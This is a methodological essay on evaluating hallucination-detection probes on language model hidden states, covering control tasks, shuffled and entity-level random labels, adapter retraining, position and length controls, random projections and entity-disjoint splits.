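A researcher could test whether adapters rely on signs of error by building a test set without them. One way is to take correct statements about two similar people, swap a detail such as the birth years of two minor painters, and include both the original and swapped statements. Every name and year then appears equally often in true and false statements, with the same wording, so neither obscurity nor style reveals the label. The adapters' advantage should disappear on this set if it comes from signs of error, but remain for facts the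 model knows if it comes from existing knowledge.

Testing whether adapters read the model's knowledge requires a measure of what the model knows. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a suitable knowledge score, which is the share of correct responses when the model is asked the same question repeatedly, each time after three randomly chosen examples of questions with answers. The score can be too low because a model may store a fact without reliably producing it, and adapters might retrieve such facts. A gain on facts with low scores would therefore need a second check with different prompts.

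To test whether adapters learn new facts, a researcher could randomly split the LongFact++ topics into two halves and train a linear probe and an adapter probe on each. All four probes would then judge answers to new questions from both halves, so each test entity would get scores from probes trained on its topic and from probes that weren't. If adapters learn new facts, their gain over linear probes should be larger when the training data covered the topic, especially for entities that appeared word for word in the training answers. If adapters instead read the model's existing knowledge or detect general signs of error, the gain should be about the same either way.

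Random assignment is important for this test. Without it, comparing entities that did and didn't occur in the training data would be misleading, because those that did are probably more famous and the model is more likely to know about them already.

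## Control tasks built for hallucination labels

A control task measures how much a head can memorise when memorising is the only way to succeed. Several recent studies of hidden states report a control with random labels, but in some of them memorising can't succeed either, so the result doesn't measure the head's capacity.

### Shuffled labels give 0.5 for any head

In the usual control task, a researcher shuffles the labels among all the items, trains a new probe on the shuffled labels and tests it on held-out items. Lee and colleagues report a random-label AUROC of 0.500 ± 0.003 and call this a selectivity control.

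As in the 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each held-out item has its own random label, so nothing a head memorises in training helps on the test set. The expected AUROC is 0.5 for both a linear head with 4,097 parameters and an adapter probe with 39 million.

Subtracting 0.5 from every head's real score leaves the differences between heads unchanged. Lee and colleagues' linear and MLP probes both average 0.952, so both would have a selectivity of 0.452.

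*The Model's Tell* (2026) has the same problem. It describes probes that detect attempts to extract confidential text, such as a system prompt, from a language model. After retraining on shuffled labels, the probes for two Gemma models scored between 0.500 and 0.521 on system prompts. A probe that had memorised every sample would also have scored about 0.5, so these scores don't support the paper's conclusion that the original probes had not memorised specific samples.

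Shuffled labels are still useful for finding mistakes in the procedure. If test items leak into the training set with their shuffled labels, a head that memorises them will score well above 0.5. Choosing a layer by its test score also inflates the result. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained a linear probe at every second layer and reported the one with the highest AUROC on 200 test statements. With 100 statements of each class, the AUROC of a probe that performs at chance has a standard error of 0.041, so the best of 16 such probes would average about 0.57 if they were independent. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real bias is probably smaller. Training on shuffled labels and choosing the layer the same way would estimate it.

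This test does not detect duplicates. If a dataset contains the same statement twice, as Aiersilan's synthetic set may, shuffling usually gives the two copies unrelated labels, so the control scores 0.5 even though the duplicates raise the real score.

### One random label for each entity

A control for probe capacity needs labels that recur, as in the original control tasks for parts of speech. For hallucinated entities, the natural unit to label is the entity string. The researcher assigns a random label to each distinct string in the data, such as "1867" or "Marie Curie", and every mention of that string gets the same label in both the training and test sets. The language model's knowledge can't help the probe predict these labels, because they have nothing to do with truth.

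Suppose that 60% of the mentions in a test set repeat a string from the training set, and that the labels are balanced. A head that has memorised every string gets the repeated mentions right and guesses on the others:

control accuracy = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

On the control task, a head that memorises strings scores 0.80, and a head that can't scores 0.50. If both heads have an accuracy of 0.85 on the real labels, the selectivity is 0.05 for the head that memorises and 0.35 for the other. The 0.80 is the ceiling that Hewitt and Liang describe for control tasks, including chance accuracy on new strings.

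A selectivity of 0.05 doesn't prove that the head memorised anything when it learned the real labels. A lookup table gives an upper limit on how much memorising strings could have helped. For each test mention, the table returns the most common real label of that string in the training data, or a guess if the string is new. Suppose 60% of test mentions repeat a training string, and the table is right on 90% of them. It misses some because the same date can be right in one sentence and wrong in another. If it guesses correctly on half of the new strings, its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. A head with an accuracy of 0.85 must have used something besides the labels of individual strings.

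The ceiling changes when the score is AUROC. If the head gives memorised strings scores near 0 or 1 and new strings scores in between, it ranks a hallucinated mention above a correct one whenever at least one of the two strings is memorised. Both strings are new in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the pairs, and the head ranks half of those correctly, so its AUROC is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. That is higher than the 0.894 of the adapter probe that Obeso and colleagues trained for Llama-3.1-8B on LongFact. Selectivity in AUROC can therefore be negative for a good detector, and it isn't comparable with selectivity in accuracy.

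Scoring repeated and new strings separately avoids much of this difficulty. In the example, the memorising head gets 1.0 on repeated strings and 0.5 on new ones, while the other head gets 0.5 on both. The score on repeated strings measures memory directly. The score on new strings should be 0.5 for every head, so a higher value suggests a mistake in the procedure. Separate scores matter most when repetition is rare. If only 10% of test mentions repeat a training string, a head with perfect memory gets an overall accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for a head with none.

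A few common strings can dominate the result. If "United States" accounts for 5% of all mentions, its random label noticeably shifts the share of mentions that count as hallucinated. To correct for this, researchers can draw several sets of labels and average the scores. Jiang used ten random assignments across three model seeds for a control on small sequence models.

### One random label for each question

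When each answer has a single label, the question can replace the entity string. All answers to a question then share its random label, whether they are true or false.

Lee and colleagues could run this control on the TruthfulQA data they already have. With about five answers per question and 80% of the items in each training set, the chance that the training set contains no other answer to a test answer's question is roughly 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so the ceiling is practically 1. Aiersilan uses two answers per question and trains on 70% of the items, so a random split would give a ceiling of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

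On supplied answers, though, this control measures how well a head memorizes questions, which doesn't help with the real labels because each question has both true and false answers. Memorizing questions would help on a model's own text if the dataset contains several answers to the same question, because a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again.

### Retraining the adapters

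The control task for an adapter probe requires retraining both the adapters and the head on the control labels, starting from the original language model. Keeping the adapters from the real task and training only a new linear head would measure how well the head's 4,097 parameters can memorize labels, but would leave out the tens of millions of parameters in the adapters.

The control run should use the same rank, head layer, loss, learning rate and number of steps as the real run, and differ only in its labels. It should also use the same penalty for changing the language model, because the penalty limits what the adapters can do. For example, a control for the probe that Obeso and colleagues trained with the KL penalty at λ = 0.5 would need that same penalty. The KL divergence at the end of each run would be a useful second result. If memorising arbitrary labels requires a much larger change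 to the model than learning the real ones, a strong penalty might suppress memorising without making detection much worse.

The number of training steps is harder to choose. Starace and colleagues stopped after as many steps as the real task needed, which estimates how much the head memorises in ordinary training. Training until the loss stops falling estimates the most it can memorise. Recording the control score throughout training would give both estimates.

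The heads should differ clearly on a large dataset. Suppose the training text contains 20,000 distinct strings, with one hidden state for each. By Cover's formula, a linear head on 4,096 dimensions almost certainly cannot fit random labels for all of them, although it can still beat guessing. The adapters have about 39 million parameters in which to store 20,000 bits, one per string. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) tests adapters on a much harder memory task, in which the adapted model has to reproduce the exact answer to every training question. With only 280 training items, as in Aiersilan's dataset, the linear head can fit any labels, so the control might not separate the heads.

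The control also depends on how easily a head can identify a string from its hidden state. An extra test would be to fit two linear heads to the control labels, one on the original hidden states and the other on the hidden states of a model whose adapters were trained on the real labels. If the second head does better, the adapters made individual strings easier to recognise, which could explain some of their advantage on the real task.

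Producing the control labels takes no extra work once the entities are marked. Training an adapter probe for Llama-3.1-8B on ten sets of these labels would take less than 20 hours on one H100 GPU.

### Two controls for position

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) shows how to design a control around a particular shortcut. The paper studies chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. They took the hidden state of each token in a chain and inserted it into a second run, where the prompt told the model to answer without any steps. They labelled the hidden state as recovering if the model then answered correctly, and as failed otherwise. A linear probe predicted this label from the hidden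 state with an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen.

Hidden states from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do better than chance from the token's position alone. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two kinds of control label. Their origin control gives each position a random label that stays the same for all questions in a task. Their within-position control shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions count as successes.

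| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Positions recur in every chain, so what a probe learns about them in training applies to the test set, which is why the controls score above 0.5. Shuffling all the labels without regard to position would have lowered the control scores to about 0.5 and raised the apparent selectivity for Llama from 0.284 to 0.336.

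The two controls can give very different results on the same task. When Qwen had to track three objects as they changed places, the real probe scored 0.802, the origin control 0.711 and the within-position control 0.532. The probe learned arbitrary labels for positions fairly well, but the positions' real success rates helped it little.

Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model. The lowest value was 0.042, for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the real probe scored only 0.524.

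All hidden states from one question stay in the same fold, so no probe is tested on a chain it was trained on. Each control probe uses the L2 penalty chosen for the real probe of the same fold. Tuning the penalty separately could have made the control probe more or less flexible than the real one, and the difference in AUROC would then have partly reflected the tuning.

These controls account only for position. Within-position shuffling breaks the link between a hidden state and its question, so a probe that recognised easy kinds of question could still beat the control. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested only linear probes, so their selectivity figures can't be used to compare probe heads.

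Hallucination researchers could use the same method for any cue they suspect. In a made-up dataset, half the answers are short and half are long, and 30% of the short ones and 70% of the long ones are hallucinated. Shuffling the labels among answers of similar length preserves these rates. A head that uses only length would have an AUROC of 0.70 on the shuffled labels, because it would rank the answer labeled hallucinated above the one labeled correct in 49% of pairs and tie in 42%. A probe that scores 0.85 on the real labels therefore has a selectivity of 0.15 against length, compared with 0.35 under a full shuffle. To control for entities, researchers could group answers by entity type, such as dates and people, or by how obscure the entities are.

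### Length and text without hidden states

The simplest check for a shortcut is to predict the labels from the shortcut alone. Answer length alone reached an AUROC of at most 0.610 on Lee and colleagues' three datasets. They also removed the part of the signal that a regression on length could predict, which changed the probes' AUROC by no more than 0.003. The probes' performance therefore does not come mainly from a steady tendency for hallucinated answers to be longer or shorter.

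They don't rule out every use of length. Suppose half the hallucinated answers in a dataset have 2 words and half have 20, while all the correct ones have 10. Length alone then has an AUROC of 0.5, even though it determines every label. An MLP could learn this pattern from a hidden state that encodes length linearly, but a linear head could not. A comparison of heads should therefore use a length baseline that can also fit nonlinear patterns, for example by estimating a separate hallucination rate for each range of lengths.

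A classifier given only the text, not the hidden states, covers many more cues at once. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) proposes a baseline that compares the wording of the hallucinated answer with that of the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. Its reported AUROC is 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. But the score, as defined, is the same for both answers in a pair, so it's unclear how it ranks individual answers. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier, which gave similar results on the same two benchmarks, is a cleaner test because it scores each answer separately.

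Hussain and Kantarcioglu's baseline falls to about 0.50 on text that models generated freely, which they take as a sign that the remaining signal is genuine. But one of their two generated datasets is RAGTruth, where Rathmayr and colleagues found that answer length alone predicts hallucinations better than chance, so text cues evidently exist there even if this baseline misses them. All 22 of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detection methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, far below Rathmayr and colleagues' tuned linear probes. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used much less data, 500 answers in total, which may explain much of the gap.

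*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) reports that a text-only baseline, which uses just short sequences of words, had an AUROC of 0.836 on Llama-3.2-3B's own TriviaQA answers and 0.873 on Qwen2.5-3B's. For Llama, it scored higher than three detectors that use the model's probabilities or repeated samples. But Llama got only 12 of 200 questions right and Qwen only 5, so the confidence intervals are wide and the ranking could easily change.

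Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a detector as explained by wording if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the text baseline. Two detectors with the same AUROC can make different mistakes, so a better test is whether adding the hidden state to the text classifier improves its predictions.

The text-only check can also compare heads. A researcher could convert each answer into a vector with a small, separate text model and train a linear head and an MLP on those vectors. If the MLP beats the linear head by as much on these vectors as on the language model's hidden states, its advantage probably comes from wording. Repeating a result on several language models does not replace this check. Lee and colleagues cite the agreement between Llama, Mistral and Qwen as evidence that the mean shift is not an artefact, but all three models processed the same answers, so a cue in the wording would appear in all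 three.

### Random projections

A random projection multiplies the hidden state h by a random matrix R with, say, 100 rows, and gives the head the 100 resulting numbers. A linear head on these numbers is still a linear head on h, since

w·(Rh) = (Rᵀw)·h

but its weights now lie in a random 100-dimensional subspace. It can memorise far less. By Cover's formula, the point at which a linear head can fit half of all labellings drops from 8,194 hidden states to 202.

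If the score on the real labels stays high while the control score falls, the head didn't need its extra capacity to memorise. Running a linear head and an MLP on the same projections would show whether any MLP advantage remains at low dimension. A drop in the real score is harder to interpret, because projection may remove a signal that depends on a few precise directions.

A similar test trains the probe on randomly chosen neurons, the individual numbers in a hidden state. Lee and colleagues trained logistic regression on 100 random neurons and got an average AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.919 for 100 neurons chosen for their usefulness and 0.950 for all of them. The random neurons kept about three quarters of the all-neuron probe's performance above chance. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) similarly found that a few hundred random neurons did nearly as well as the best selection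 for medical hallucinations.

These results show that detection does not depend on a small, special set of neurons. Anyone who claims to have found "hallucination neurons" should compare them with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, which may already give an AUROC above 0.8.

### Untrained models

Another check replaces the language model's weights with random ones and trains the same head on the hidden states. Random weights encode no facts, but the hidden states still reflect which words are in the text. A high score would mean that the head can learn the labels from the words. A low score would show that training the language model made the labels easier to extract, though this could be because the model learned style as well as facts.

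The amount of training data affects the comparison because a flexible head, given enough examples, may learn the task even from random hidden states. Hewitt and Liang cite 2018 work by Zhang and Bowman in which small training sets were effective at separating trained models from random ones, so it would make sense to repeat the check at several training set sizes.

A low score on an untrained model is weaker evidence for adapters than for a probe on a frozen model, because adapters may need trained layers to learn anything. Li and colleagues' trainable input vectors learned almost nothing in a model with random weights but memorised the control labels well in the trained model. Testing on an untrained model can show that adapters depend on what the model has already learned, but measuring how much they can memorise requires retraining them on recurring random labels.

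### Splits with no shared entities

Controls and lookup tables estimate what memorising could contribute. Testing on entities that never had a label in training prevents that contribution.

Short questions are simple to split between training and test sets. Mishra and colleagues took 500 medical exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and kept both answers in the same set. An MLP with 128 hidden units gave no meaningful gain over logistic regression. This supports other studies in which linear and nonlinear probes performed about equally on supplied answers, though those studies may have let questions overlap between the sets. But splitting by question doesn't fully separate entities, because the same drug or disease can occur in several questions.

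They also held out whole medical specialties, training on seven and testing on eight others. The linear probe's AUROC fell by only about 0.03, so it can't have relied much on labels for particular conditions. When they tested the same probe on other medical exams, AUROC fell by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on the other. Even when the training and test sets share no entities, a probe can still rely on patterns specific to one dataset.

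Long answers are harder to separate into training and test sets because common names and years occur in so many of them. Putting every answer that mentions "United States" in one set would leave hardly any for the other. A practical alternative is to split the strings instead of the answers. The researcher randomly assigns each string to training or testing, leaves the tokens of the test strings out of the training loss, and scores only those strings in new answers. The language model still processes the test strings during training, but the probe is never trained on their labels. Variants such as "Curie" and "Marie Curie" have to go in the same set.

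### The missing comparison

No study appears to report selectivity for linear, MLP and adapter heads on the same hallucination data.

The missing experiment would train all three heads on the same long answers, once with the real labels and several times with a random label for each entity string. It would then measure how well the heads trained on real labels predict those labels for strings whose labels were left out of training. Adapters would probably score highest on the random labels, but that alone would not count against them. If their advantage over the linear head stayed near 0.04 on the held-out strings, memorised entities could not explain it.
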